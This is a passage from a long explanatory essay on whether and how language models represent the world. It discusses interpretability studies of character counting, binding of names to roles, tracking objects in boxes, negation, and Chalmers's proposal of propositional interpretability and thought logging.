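They also misled the model without editing its activations. In listings of changes to computer code, the string "@@" can mark a place where a line count should start again. When the researchers inserted it into the sentence about aluminum without changing the line's length, some of the heads that count characters attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer correctly predicted the new line. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

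An attention head uses how points on one curve relate to points on another, and it works for many line widths. This is very good evidence that a network exploits a structural resemblance. The character count is a magnitude rather than a picture, since no part of the activation stands for the first ten characters of the line. It also lacks the separate subject and predicate of a proposition.

This could also be described as ten rough statements about the length of the line, one for each of the overlapping features the researchers found. One feature is active between about 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between about 45 and 65. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two views of the same thing, but find the curve simpler. The curve also explains why a single rotation works for lines of different widths, which would be puzzling if the model used separate statements.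 *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports features with similar hill-shaped activity in openly available models, so the method isn't unique to Claude.

### The world, or only text?

It is easy to see how a model trained on text can represent the number of characters on a line, since that is a fact about text, but it is less clear how it could represent cities or colours. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages of two English speakers so well that it can impersonate one of the speakers. They think that because the octopus has never come across a coconut, it could not represent coconuts however well it used the word.

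Structural resemblance seems to offer an answer, because the octopus could learn how coconuts relate to other things without ever touching one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that language models already meet the structural condition for representation, partly citing studies of colour and direction. Williams is more cautious, because text has its own structure, which partly mirrors the world's. If people use "turquoise" and "navy" in similar contexts, a model that has learned only how people use these words will also mirror the similarity of the colours, as a side effect.

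What counts as success also depends on how the model was trained. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" has predicted the text correctly but got the fact wrong. Next-token training rewards the probable word. Later training on human ratings can reward true answers because they are true, so Williams thinks it can give a model tasks that concern the world.

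Even a model that only predicts text might represent the world. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, it could start with the correct capital and then alter its answer. Williams suggests testing this by adjusting a model's activations to fit either the real capitals or the cities that people most often mention with each country. "Australia" would move closer to "Canberra" in the first case and to "Sydney" in the second. If the model exploits a resemblance between its activations and the world, fitting them to the real capitals should improve its performance more.

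Chen, Gan and colleagues tested only the fit with real locations, and they scored the models on true answers although both had been trained only to predict text. So it is still unclear which structure the models used. The proposed experiment also works only where the facts differ from the patterns of text, and for most countries the two may be too similar to tell apart.

### Haugeland's three genera

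Maps and magnitudes fit easily between pictures and sentences. The philosopher John Haugeland drew the boundaries differently. In an essay from around 1990, he asked whether there are three genera of representation: logical, iconic and distributed. Logical representations include sentences and formulas, and iconic ones include pictures. Haugeland distinguished the genera by the structure of their contents. Martin Roth's *Haugeland on Representational Genera* explains that he rejected the usual view that a picture and a sentence can have the same content in different formats.

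The sentence "The Earth is round" identifies an object and a property. Haugeland held that a silhouette of the Earth against a bright background represents only a pattern of light and dark from some point of view, even though it seems to show the same fact. If the Earth were transparent, the sentence could still be true but the silhouette could not be accurate. Translating a picture into a description therefore takes knowledge of the world, because the picture doesn't represent the objects and properties that the description mentions.

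This only seems to conflict with Anderson's proof, which requires no such knowledge. The statements in the L example described only filled cells. To get from the grid of the cup and the plate to LEFT-OF(cup, plate), a system also has to identify the shape on the left as a cup.

One reader objected to Roth's post that a picture and a sentence can be about the same object and its properties, even if they present them differently. The example of Ursula von der Leyen's face uses "content" in this sense. Another reader proposed a continuum from a full-scale model through photographs, drawings, underground maps and graphs to sentences, with fewer and more abstract resemblances at each step. A continuum seems to suit maps better than a firm boundary, because an underground map shows the stations in order but doesn't preserve many of the distances between them.

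Distributed representation is harder to place on this scale. In the standard definition, from Hinton (1986), each item corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many items. That definition is about how units correspond to items, but Van Gelder's *Distributed vs. local representation* reports that Haugeland looked for the essence of the category in its contents. On Haugeland's principle, distributed representations are a separate genus only if they have a distinctive kind of content. Spreading a sentence over a thousand units wouldn't put it in a separate genus, because its content would still be logical.

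Tim van Gelder defended a different reason for treating distribution as a natural kind. In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation*, he identified superposition as its essence, meaning that a system uses the same resources to represent several contents at once. The weights of a network are the standard example, since one set of weights can store many associations between inputs and outputs. However, LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* points out that superposition doesn't always distinguish networks from traditional symbolic systems. Those systems can also represent concepts as collections of features, and a feature such as "has a handle" might belong to both "cup" and "jug".

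### Do networks represent only as a whole?

If a network spreads all its information across all its parts, perhaps no part represents anything alone. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, develops this idea in arguing against researchers who infer scientific discoveries from a network's hidden layers. For example, one team trained a network to predict an energy property of materials and concluded that its first layer grouped chemical elements much as the periodic table does. Duede accepts that a network's inputs and outputs represent the thing it models, but sees no good general reason to think the units in between do.

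On the strongest reading of "distributed", every weight contributes to every content, so only the network's whole function represents anything. Duede compares this to a Fourier transform, which describes a signal as a sum of waves. A change at any point in the signal alters the whole transform. Similarly, changing one weight can affect the network's whole function, and so can adding one training example or retraining the network. Duede concludes that any single unit's contribution depends too much on such accidents for the unit to have a specific meaning.

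Researchers have found many local features and edited them with specific effects. They can change one disc in Othello-GPT's record of the board, or one count in Claude's internal record, and the network then behaves as if that disc or count were different. The weights are fixed after training, so a unit can have a stable role in one network even if another training run would have given that role to a different unit. Similarly, two maps can show motorways in different colours and both still be meaningful.

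The comparison with Fourier transforms also supports the opposite view. A steady musical note is spread over every moment of a recording, but in the transform it is a sharp peak at one frequency, so something can be spread out in one description and local in another. In the small network that detected cups and plates, neither unit represented the cup alone, but a direction across both of them did. Duede's argument gives good reason to test labels on single units before trusting them, but it doesn't show that only the whole network represents anything.

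### Is "vector" the name of a format?

Representing things with vectors does not make a network's representations a third kind, because the forty cells of the cup grid are also a vector, and so are a city's latitude and longitude.

A vector can also implement a formula. Let "cup" be (1, 2) and "plate" be (3, 1). To represent LEFT-OF(cup, plate), a network could store the sum of the two arguments, (4, 3), followed by the first minus the second, (−2, 1):

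LEFT-OF(cup, plate) = (4, 3, −2, 1)
LEFT-OF(plate, cup) = (4, 3, 2, −1)

Each of the four numbers depends on both objects, so this is a distributed representation by Hinton's definition. Yet a later layer can recover the arguments with weighted sums. Half the sum of (4, 3) and (−2, 1) is (1, 2), the cup, and half the difference is (3, 1), the plate. A few more numbers could represent the relation, which would let the network replace LEFT-OF with HEAVIER-THAN.

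Van Gelder's *Why distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic* (1990) takes the opposite view. Others thought of distribution as just one way to implement symbols. The example supports them, at least if "distributed" is used in Hinton's sense, but it doesn't show that trained networks use such a scheme. If later layers responded to the four numbers only as a whole, for instance by comparing them with stored examples, a researcher could still recover the arguments, but the network wouldn't use them separately.

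"Vector" therefore seems to describe the medium, much as "ink on paper" describes the medium of both maps and sentences. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani propose sorting formats by what computations can do to the vehicles, but adding, scaling and rotating are too general to mark out a distinct vector format. The filters that slide over a picture also work by weighted sums, and so does the recovery of the cup from (4, 3, −2, 1). We therefore have to look at what the arithmetic accomplishes. In Claude, it lines up a character count with a slightly larger line width, and "magnitude" is a more informative name for that than "vector".

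## Do language models contain anything like a proposition?

A language model that reads "Greg is a nurse. Anna is a pilot." could activate four concepts: Greg, nurse, Anna and pilot. It could activate the same four for "Greg is a pilot. Anna is a nurse." If each concept has its own direction and the network just adds these directions, both texts give the same sum, and no later layer can recover who does which job from that sum. This is the binding problem, which psychologists and neural network researchers have discussed for decades.

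Pictures and formulas can both show which property belongs to which thing. In a picture of a blue cup and a white plate, the blue is in the same place as the cup. In the formula WORKS-AS(Greg, nurse), the name and the job are arguments of the same predicate. A network could also have a separate unit for every combination, such as Greg-the-nurse. But with 60 names and 60 jobs it would need 3,600 units, and none of them would have one part for Greg and another for nursing.

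Transformers have an advantage because each word has its own residual stream, so the network doesn't have to add "Greg" and "Anna" together. But a component that answers "What is Anna's job?" still has to find the right word. It could take the first job mentioned after her name, which works for the first text but not for "Greg and Anna are a nurse and a pilot, respectively".

### Beakers and chests

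In an early study, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked inside two language models, BART and T5, for records of who or what has which property. They trained the models further on two kinds of text. One consisted of instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers, and the other came from a text-based game in which a player explores rooms and opens chests.

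The researchers then trained linear probes to judge statements about the situation at the end of a text, such as "the chest contains the key". In the game, a probe chose between true, false and unknown, because the player might not have looked in the chest yet. With T5, the probes judged every statement correctly for 96.9 per cent of the objects and pairs of objects in the game and 75.5 per cent of the beakers. They got the whole situation right 53.8 per cent of the time in the game and 14.3 per cent with the beakers. Assuming that no beaker ever changes gives the right contents for 62.7 per cent of them, so the evidence from the beakers is real but modest.

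An intervention on T5's activations gave better evidence. The researchers used two texts that began with the same list of beakers. In the first text, the first beaker was then emptied; in the second text, the second beaker was. The researchers replaced the first text's activations for the description of the second beaker with those from the second text. If these activations recorded that the beaker was now empty, the model should behave as if both beakers were empty, although this was true in neither text. After the change, 75.4 per cent of the instructions T5 generated were consistent with two empty beakers, compared with 37.9 per cent before.

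The model therefore keeps information about each beaker in a piece that researchers can move. But the experiment doesn't show what form the information takes, because moving a small picture of an empty beaker would have had the same effect. The statements came from the researchers, who gave them to the probe one at a time.

### Probes that assemble statements

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built a tool that assembles statements itself. They studied Tulu-2-13b, a version of the language model Llama 2, as it processed text about where two people lived, what work they did and what they liked to eat.

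The tool relies on something Feng and Steinhardt had found a year earlier. The activation at a word seems to be the sum of a part for the word's meaning and a part that works like a tag:

activation at "Greg" = Greg + first name tag
activation at "nurse" = nurse + first attribute tag
activation at "Anna" = Anna + second name tag
activation at "pilot" = pilot + second attribute tag

The model links a name to an attribute if their tags match. If researchers swap the tags on "Greg" and "Anna", the model answers that Greg, rather than Anna, is the pilot.

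To read the tags, the researchers had to find the directions in which they lie. They did this in four steps, using texts about which country each person lives in:

1. They averaged activations over 200 texts with different names and countries. The meanings roughly cancelled out, which left the difference between the first tag and the second.
2. They used this difference to move all the tags to the midpoint between first and second. The model then had no way to tell who lived where and could only guess.
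3. They added a small change *x* to one name and *y* to one country, with the opposite changes to the other pair, and measured the probability F(*x*, *y*) of a correct answer.
4. They calculated how the effect of *x* depends on *y*, which is the second derivative H = ∂²F/∂*x*∂*y*. Only matching changes restore the link between a person and a country, so the largest components of H show where the tags are.

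Fifty directions out of 5,120 were enough to swap the tags without changing the names. The researchers found these using texts about two people, but the directions also worked for a third. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, found directions that could swap the first two people but not the second and third.

The finished tool uses simple probes to find the names, countries, jobs and foods in a text. It then assigns each country, job or food to the name with the best-matching tag and outputs statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). The researchers trained the probes on simple sentences made from templates, then tested the tool on short stories with the same content and on Spanish translations of the stories. The table compares the tool's statements with the answers the model gave when asked. A score of 1 means that the list of statements was exactly right, and both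 missing and false statements lower the score.

| Text | Asking the model | Probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Stories, after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations, model trained to answer them wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

In the last two rows, the model's answers became much worse but its record of the text stayed largely correct, so the record can't just be an early version of the answer. Other tests used texts in which, for example, a woman was a chief executive. Both the answers and the probes leaned towards the stereotype, but the probes did so less. This suggests that the bias affects both how the model links people to attributes and how it answers questions afterwards.

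The tool found all six statements in 55 per cent of the stories, while asking the model yielded all six in 93 per cent. When a text mentioned three people, the measure of how well tags match did not clearly separate the second person from the third.

The tool never reads "WorksAs" from the network, which is its main limitation as evidence about format. It finds the pair (Greg, nurse) and supplies the predicate because "nurse" is on its list of jobs. This wouldn't work for "Greg trained Anna", where both arguments are people and the order matters. Feng and colleagues have good evidence that the model binds things to attributes, but not that it represents the relation between them as a separate part.

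### Putting Eve in Beth's place

The most thorough study so far, *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026), tested 11 open models on relations. The models read short texts with two statements about three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." They then had to answer questions such as whether Alice is Carol's grandmother. The 14 settings included family trees, comparisons of height and age, genes that activate or repress each other, and variables that are equal or unequal. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually work out the unstated relation, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

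The researchers recorded a model's activations for several texts, combined parts of these recordings into a "mosaic", and asked the model questions while holding the mosaic fixed. In the first experiment, they started with the activations for the text about Alice, Beth and Carol and replaced those at the first "Beth" with the activations at "Eve" from "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona."

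If a model stores a relation as an attribute of the person, so that the activations at "Eve" contain "has mother Daisy", it should still output "Daisy" as Eve's mother after the swap. But if it stores a name together with a role in the family, Eve should take over Beth's role, and her mother should be Alice. The models output "Alice", and they also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter.

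The answer about Carol is surprising, because the second sentence still contained the activations for "Beth". If the model had only remembered the order of the words, the mosaic would have amounted to "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", and Eve would have had no daughter. The same would be true if the model stored two separate relations connected only by the name "Beth". Qin and colleagues conclude that it has a stand-in for the middle person, which both sentences share and which does not depend on her name:

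△ has daughter □, □ has daughter ○
△ = Alice, □ = Beth, ○ = Carol

After the swap, □ has two names. When the researchers asked one of the models who Alice's daughter was, it divided its probability between "Beth" and "Eve".

The stand-in might simply be "the second person mentioned". The researchers moved names to different positions in the text and swapped the position signals that the network adds, and neither change made much difference. But these tests don't rule out a code for the order in which people first appear. Such a code would still count as a symbol, since logicians also number their variables.

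### Swapping roles by addition

The next experiment tested how names and roles combine. The simplest possibility is that the activation **a** for a name *n* in a role *s* is a sum:

**a**(*n*, *s*) ≈ φ(*n*) + φ(*s*)

Here φ(*n*) depends only on the name and φ(*s*) only on the role. If this is right, φ(Daisy) cancels out of the difference between Daisy as granddaughter and Daisy as grandmother, so adding the same difference should turn Alice from a grandmother into a granddaughter.

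Suppose each activation has two numbers, the role of grandmother adds (0, 5) and the role of granddaughter adds (4, 0):

| Name | Name alone | As grandmother | As granddaughter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daisy | (2, 2) | (2, 7) | (6, 2) |
| Alice | (1, 2) | (1, 7) | (5, 2) |
| Carol | (3, 1) | (3, 6) | (7, 1) |

For Daisy, the difference is (6, 2) − (2, 7) = (4, −5). Adding this to Alice as grandmother gives (5, 2), which is Alice as granddaughter. Subtracting it from Carol as granddaughter gives (3, 6), which is Carol as grandmother. The researchers did the same with the models' real activations, and the models' answers changed as if Alice and Carol had swapped places.

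This worked in most settings and models. It failed for some comparisons of order, possibly because later words, which the researchers had not edited, still held copies of the old information.

The scheme solves the binding problem because the model adds each role to a name at that name's own position in the text, and keeps the positions separate. Addition alone would not be enough, because the sum of Alice, grandmother, Carol and granddaughter is the same no matter who has which role.

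### Links or coordinates?

A model could store the family as one link for each sentence and follow the links to answer questions. Or it could give each person a location in a shared coordinate system, which would be more like a map. If Alice is in generation 0, her daughter Beth is in generation 1 and Beth's daughter Carol is in generation 2, the model can compute that Carol is Alice's granddaughter by subtracting, without going through Beth.

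To find out, the researchers used a second text that differed only in its first relation: "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." Here Beth is in generation −1, so Carol is in generation 0 and is Alice's sister. They copied the activations for "has daughter Carol" from this text into the original. If the activations contain Carol's location, she should now be Alice's sister. If they contain only a link from Beth to Carol, she should still be Alice's granddaughter.

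In most settings and models, Carol remained the granddaughter. The structure found in the experiment behaves like a graph, with a node for each person and a labelled link for each stated relation, although the title calls it a cognitive map, psychologists' term for the internal representation that lets an animal plan a new route. The graph resembles the structural descriptions that Hinton proposed in 1979 as an alternative to Kosslyn's grid. It is also very close to a list of formulas, HAS-DAUGHTER(△, □) and HAS-DAUGHTER(□, ○), with a separate list of names.

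The clearest exceptions came from family trees. When the researchers exchanged the two texts, so that Carol's activations came from the text where she is the granddaughter, one model sometimes answered as if she had kept her location. It also had trouble answering whether Beth was Carol's mother, although Beth is her mother in both texts. Coordinates explain this well, because the mosaic combines Beth in generation −1 with Carol in generation 2, and a mother and daughter can't be three generations apart. Yet with the same mosaic, the model answered other questions as if it had only links. So it may have both kinds of information, and the researchers don't know what determines which it uses.

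Nobody has isolated the relation in the graph. In this experiment, the words "has daughter" moved together with "Carol". A stricter test would replace only the relation, for example "has daughter" with "is taller than", and keep the activations for both people.

### Memories that contradict each other

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model with this kind of graph has to go from the name "Beth" to her role, then to her mother's role, and then to her mother's name. Attention heads use keys to look up values, so the first step requires names as keys and roles as values, while the last requires roles as keys and names as values.

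The researchers tested this by averaging the names out of some keys and values. The models could still answer when names remained only in the keys of earlier layers and the values of later layers, but not the other way round. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, about 200 keys and values, roughly 1 per cent of the total, were enough, though the remaining ones were sometimes enough too.

The researchers then changed the stored information that the model uses to turn Alice's role back into a name, replacing it with "Daisy". The model still answered "Beth" when asked who Alice's daughter was, but it answered "Daisy" when asked who Beth's mother was, so the two answers were inconsistent.

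This result counts against the idea that the model uses a single picture of the family for every question. If such a picture had Daisy's name under the mother, the model would identify her as the mother however the question was asked. But the result doesn't mean that the model stored two contradictory statements about the family. The edit probably left the relation between the two roles intact and changed only the step from a role to a name, not the step from a name to a role.

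### What is in the box?

None of these families changes after the model has read about it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) uses texts in which objects move. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2". At the end, the model has to complete "Box 1 contains the".

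In CodeLlama-13B, linear probes at the last word could tell whether an object was in the box in question with almost 90 per cent accuracy, where chance was about 50 per cent. But probes for the location of each mentioned object, whichever box the question concerned, were right less than 30 per cent of the time. The model seems to gather information about one box once the text specifies which box is in question. It does not keep an up-to-date record of all seven boxes at the last word, and the researchers found no updated contents at the earlier instructions either.

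This differs from what Li, Nye and Andreas found with beakers. One likely reason is that the parts of BART and T5 that read a text let information move both forward and backward, so the activations for the opening description can reflect a later instruction. Information moves only forward in CodeLlama.

It conflicts less with the family trees, because those models also mostly combined the relations when asked. A list of statements is enough for this, whereas a picture of the boxes would need redrawing after each instruction. But a list causes trouble when statements become outdated, because "The jar is in Box 2" stays in the text after "Remove the jar from Box 2", and the model has to combine the two correctly.

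Tang and colleagues found that the models do this crudely, by marking the removed object with a tag that makes them less likely to name it, whichever box the question is about. In effect, the model stores REMOVED(jar) when it needs REMOVED(jar, Box 2). The model apparently contained the more precise information but didn't use it. A probe could read the full combination at the box number, but erasing the information there did not restore the object to the model's answers, while erasing it at the word for the object did.

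In the original texts, each object occurs only once, so the shortcut gives the right answer. The researchers therefore wrote new texts for which it should fail, and measured how often the models left out an object that was still in the box:

| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | 84% | 49% |
| There are pills in Boxes 0 and 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. | 56% | 27% |
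| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. | 62% | 1% |

The first text is odd, and a person might also suspect that the speaker meant Box 3. The second text is a fairer test, and it shows a real failure of binding. Erasing the tag corrected about three quarters of both models' mistakes on the second text. The larger model almost never made the third mistake, so some of these weaknesses may disappear as models improve.

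### "Not", "or" and "unknown"

Anderson gives three marks of a proposition: abstractness, rules of formation and truth value. Abstractness has some support, since Feng and colleagues could read the same statements from templates, stories and Spanish translations. The role swaps show that models can recombine parts, as rules of formation would allow, but nobody has tested whether the models exclude badly formed combinations. Truth value is harder to assess. The record of Greg's job can be right or wrong, but a map can be too, so this doesn't show that the record is propositional. A propositional system should also be able to deny a statement, and to store "A or B" without choosing between them.

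The best evidence on denial comes from *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested six open models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one in only 45 to 58 per cent of cases, compared with more than 90 per cent without the "not". Yet adding "not" shifted the probabilities in the right direction at least 95 per cent of the time. Attention heads in later layers caused some of the errors by promoting words that often occur with "amphibian", such as "frog". Switching off late attention layers raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent.

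The language models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B process "not" in stages. Early layers copy information about "not" to the phrase it negates, where it appears as a roughly separate direction, which looks like an operator added to a formula. The middle layers then turn the combination into a positive alternative, so "not gas" promotes "solid" and "not in Asia" promotes "America". The models also suppress the negated idea, but Zhou and colleagues found signs of this in only about 30 per cent of examples, against more than 80 per cent for the positive alternative.

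The positive alternative fits the pictorial reading, because a picture can't show a bare "not". But these prompts ask for an example, so the model eventually has to choose one. They also negate a description rather than a whole statement. A more informative test would be to tell a model that Greg is not a nurse, ask it about something else, and check whether its activations represent Greg as having another job.

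There is less evidence on "or". *A Implies B* (2024) examines how three models solve small logic problems. In one example, the rule is "A or B implies C", A is true, B is false, and the model must determine C. Some attention heads find the relevant rule, others move it to the position where the model will answer, others look up the facts, and a last group selects the answer's first letter. Most of this happens only after the model has processed the question, as with the boxes. The models wrote a correct proof 70 to 86 per cent of the time.

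This shows that the models can use an "or" in a text, but not that they represent it as a separate part. The researchers tested the two smaller models only on problems with "or", which a model can solve by looking for a true fact, without distinguishing "or" from "and". They found attention heads that respond to the logical operator only in the largest model, Gemma-2-27B, which had to solve both "or" and "and" problems. The truth values were also just words in the text, so the model could treat "true" as an attribute of A, much as it would treat a person's job.

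*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) considers sentences in which someone will go "to France or Spain, or perhaps to Germany or France". In the model's activations, each occurrence of "France" keeps some of its ordinary meaning but also takes on information from its own context. This is another example of binding, and it doesn't show whether the model keeps the choice of country undecided.

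If Alice is taller than Beth and Beth is shorter than Carol, the text doesn't settle whether Alice is taller than Carol. Qin and colleagues instructed models to answer "Unknown" in such cases, but the models did not do so reliably. As with the plate and the fork, a model could leave the order open if it stored the two comparisons as separate links, but not if it placed all three people on a single scale. The mistakes could therefore come from a scale, or they could arise later, when the model turns an undecided record into an answer. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could look for an order between Alice and Carol in the activations before the question, then remove it and see whether the model starts to answer "Unknown".

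## Should a network's states be read as beliefs and goals?

A language model that reads a story about Greg the nurse may store WORKS-AS(Greg, nurse) only as a supposition for the length of the story, without believing that Greg exists. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) argues that researchers should try to distinguish belief from supposition in such cases. This is part of what Chalmers calls propositional interpretability, which means explaining a system by its propositional attitudes, such as what it believes, wants or supposes.

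Suppose a tool shows that the concepts KILL and HUMANS are active in a model. The model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and a list of active concepts leaves out which, though that is the most important thing to know. The model's attitude to what it represents matters too, as with the robot that lays tables. A model that represents banks as often refusing loans to members of some group may believe that they do, want them to, or suppose it to work out what would follow.

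The argument is about what a model represents and its attitude toward that content, which could be in different formats. A model could represent "don't kill humans" with a formula that contains "not", or with a picture of a killing and an attitude of avoiding whatever the picture shows, like the pupil who uses the drawing of the boxer to learn how not to stand.

### Thought logging

Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought logger, a program that takes in the facts about a system's computations and outputs its attitudes as they change. His own example is a chess player's goals and judgments. For the robot that lays tables, part of a log might look like this:

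```
Goal:          the guest can reach the cup
Belief (0.9):  the guest is left-handed
Belief (0.8):  a left-handed guest can reach a cup on the left
Goal:          the cup is to the left of the plate
Action:        move the cup
```

The numbers are credences, or degrees of belief. Ideally, the log would also record which attitudes led to which others and what mechanisms produced them.

A complete log might never end. Someone who believes that the cup is on the table arguably also believes that the cup is on the table or the moon is made of cheese, and the same goes for any other statement after the "or". Chalmers therefore suggests that a log could cover only occurrent attitudes, which are active at the time and, in a network, would be in the activations. Dispositional attitudes, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the weights.

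He finds something useful in four existing methods, but none of them comes close to a thought logger:

| Method | What it offers | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal tracing (disrupting a run, then restoring parts of it to see which ones bring back a fact) | Finds where a fact matters, so that researchers can edit it | Works on one fact at a time, and the edits are fragile |
| Probes | Can test for whole propositions, with interventions as a check | Researchers must choose the propositions and know which are true |
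| Sparse autoencoders | List features that nobody chose in advance | Mostly find concepts, not propositions |
| Chain of thought (reasoning that a model writes out) | Comes in sentences and can include goals and probabilities | Often misrepresents the real process or omits parts of it |

Chalmers regards the propositional probes that paired Greg with "nurse" as a step forward because they combine concepts, though only concepts from fixed lists. Activation oracles, which came later, can answer open questions in sentences, but it is hard to tell how much of an answer comes from the activation. The largest gap is in identifying goals, because probes need examples with known answers and nobody has an independent record of a model's goals.

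### What happens to pictures?

Chalmers counts map-like and pictorial states as "generalized propositional attitudes", so he does not assume that a system with attitudes thinks in sentences. A mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings, for example, represents the world as being a certain way and can be wrong. The content of such a state might be a spatial structure, or the set of possible worlds (ways things could be) in which the representation is accurate.

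The set of scenes that fit LEFT-OF(cup, plate) includes scenes with every possible gap between the cup and the plate. The set for the cup grid is smaller because the grid also fixes the gap and the sizes. But a long list of formulas that specified the same gap and sizes would have the same set as the grid, so a log that recorded contents as sets of scenes would have the same entry for both.

Chalmers sets aside the question of format. That is reasonable for his purposes, since someone who wants to know whether a robot plans to hurt people doesn't need to know whether it plans in pictures. Because he leaves that question open, a successful thought logger would also not be evidence for a propositional format, since it could produce sentences describing a picture, as an activation oracle can.

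However, ignoring format makes it harder to predict what will happen next. Suppose two robots have identical logs, but one uses a grid and the other a list of formulas. When someone moves the cup, the first robot only has to shift its cells, but the second may miss some of the formulas it has to rewrite. If it does, the logs will differ in a way we could not have predicted from the earlier entries.

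### Could two different logs both be right?

A robot puts the cup on the left. It may want to please the guest and believe that the guest likes the cup there, or it may want to annoy the guest and believe that the guest hates it there. Both explanations fit what the robot did. The philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson worried that several incompatible interpretations of a person might fit all the evidence equally well. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, raises this problem for thought logging. If no single set of beliefs and goals fits best, the log depends partly on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either find stricter constraints on interpretation or give up the view that a system's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation assigns to it.

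Chalmers has a partial answer. He follows David Lewis, whose interpreter knows all the physical facts about the subject, whereas Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour. Researchers with access to the robot's activations could train a probe on what guests have said they like. If the probe showed that the robot represents this guest as hating the cup on the left, the kinder explanation would be harder to defend.

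Access to a network's internals doesn't fully remove the problem, because with a sufficiently complicated map, researchers can find almost any algorithm in a network. They still have to restrict the map in advance, and even then some trade-offs between credence and value could remain. If a robot acts on probability times value, a credence of 0.9 in an outcome worth 1 leads to the same choice as a credence of 0.45 in an outcome worth 2. Researchers could distinguish these cases by finding other decisions that depend on the same credence. This underdetermination seems manageable for particular beliefs that a system uses often, and more serious for a log meant to cover everything.

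A log can also omit differences that matter. Suppose two networks both answer "yes" when asked whether the cup is on the table or in the sink. One has stored that statement. The other has stored only that the cup is on the table and works out the answer when asked. The log would record both as believing "that the cup is on the table or in the sink". If we then tell them that the cup is not on the table, the first can infer that it is in the sink, but the second cannot.

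Restricting the log to active attitudes wouldn't help, because both networks actively make the judgment when we ask. Recording the mechanism behind each entry would help, but then the prediction would come from the information about the mechanism. Chalmers can accept this, because he thinks algorithmic explanations often predict better. He thinks attitudes are useful because people can understand them and because they give a system's reasons.

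### Sixteen propositions in four hidden units

A more radical objection is that a network may have no separate states for the entries to describe. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, started from how people ordinarily think about beliefs. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau may infer that the butler is lying from his belief that the hotel was closed, or from his belief that the train wasn't running. Even if he had both beliefs, we assume that there is a fact about which one he used. On this view, beliefs are separate states that we can gain or lose one at a time, and each can be active while others are inactive.

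Ramsey and colleagues then built a network that seems to work differently. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and they trained it to judge 16 statements, of which ten were true and six false. The first eight inputs coded the animal and the other eight coded what it was supposed to have:

| Statement | Animal | Property | Correct output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | 1 |
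| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | 1 |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | 1 |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | 0 |

Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", which were not among the 16 training statements. The codes for dogs, cats and fish all differ from one another in four places, so the network probably got these right because of what it had learned about the animals, not because the code for cats looks more like the code for dogs than the code for fish.

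If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has only 68 weights, and it uses many of them for every statement. No part of it stores "Dogs have fur" alone. When Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs", the weights differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new fact. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition the network used, and argued that if human memory works like this, beliefs do not exist.

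The inputs have separate parts for subject and predicate, but the objection is about what happens to that structure once the network stores the information in its weights.

One reply is that the belief is the distinct pattern that "Dogs have fur" produces in the four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last, whereas the pattern exists only while the network is processing the statement. A tendency to produce the pattern does last, but it depends on the same weights as all the other tendencies. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* objects to concluding from networks that beliefs don't exist. Quantum physics doesn't include tables and chairs in its basic description of the world, but we don't conclude that they don't exist.

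Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out a hidden code that stored each proposition separately, and that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument. In 1990 nobody had good tools for finding such a code.

### Editing one fact

Researchers now try to change single facts in much larger networks. In a 2022 study that Chalmers discusses, Meng, Bau and colleagues gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continued with "Paris". They disrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", then restored them piece by piece. Restoring certain activations in a middle layer did more to bring back "Paris" than restoring any others, except those at the end of the network. When the researchers adjusted that layer so that the model produced "Rome", the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

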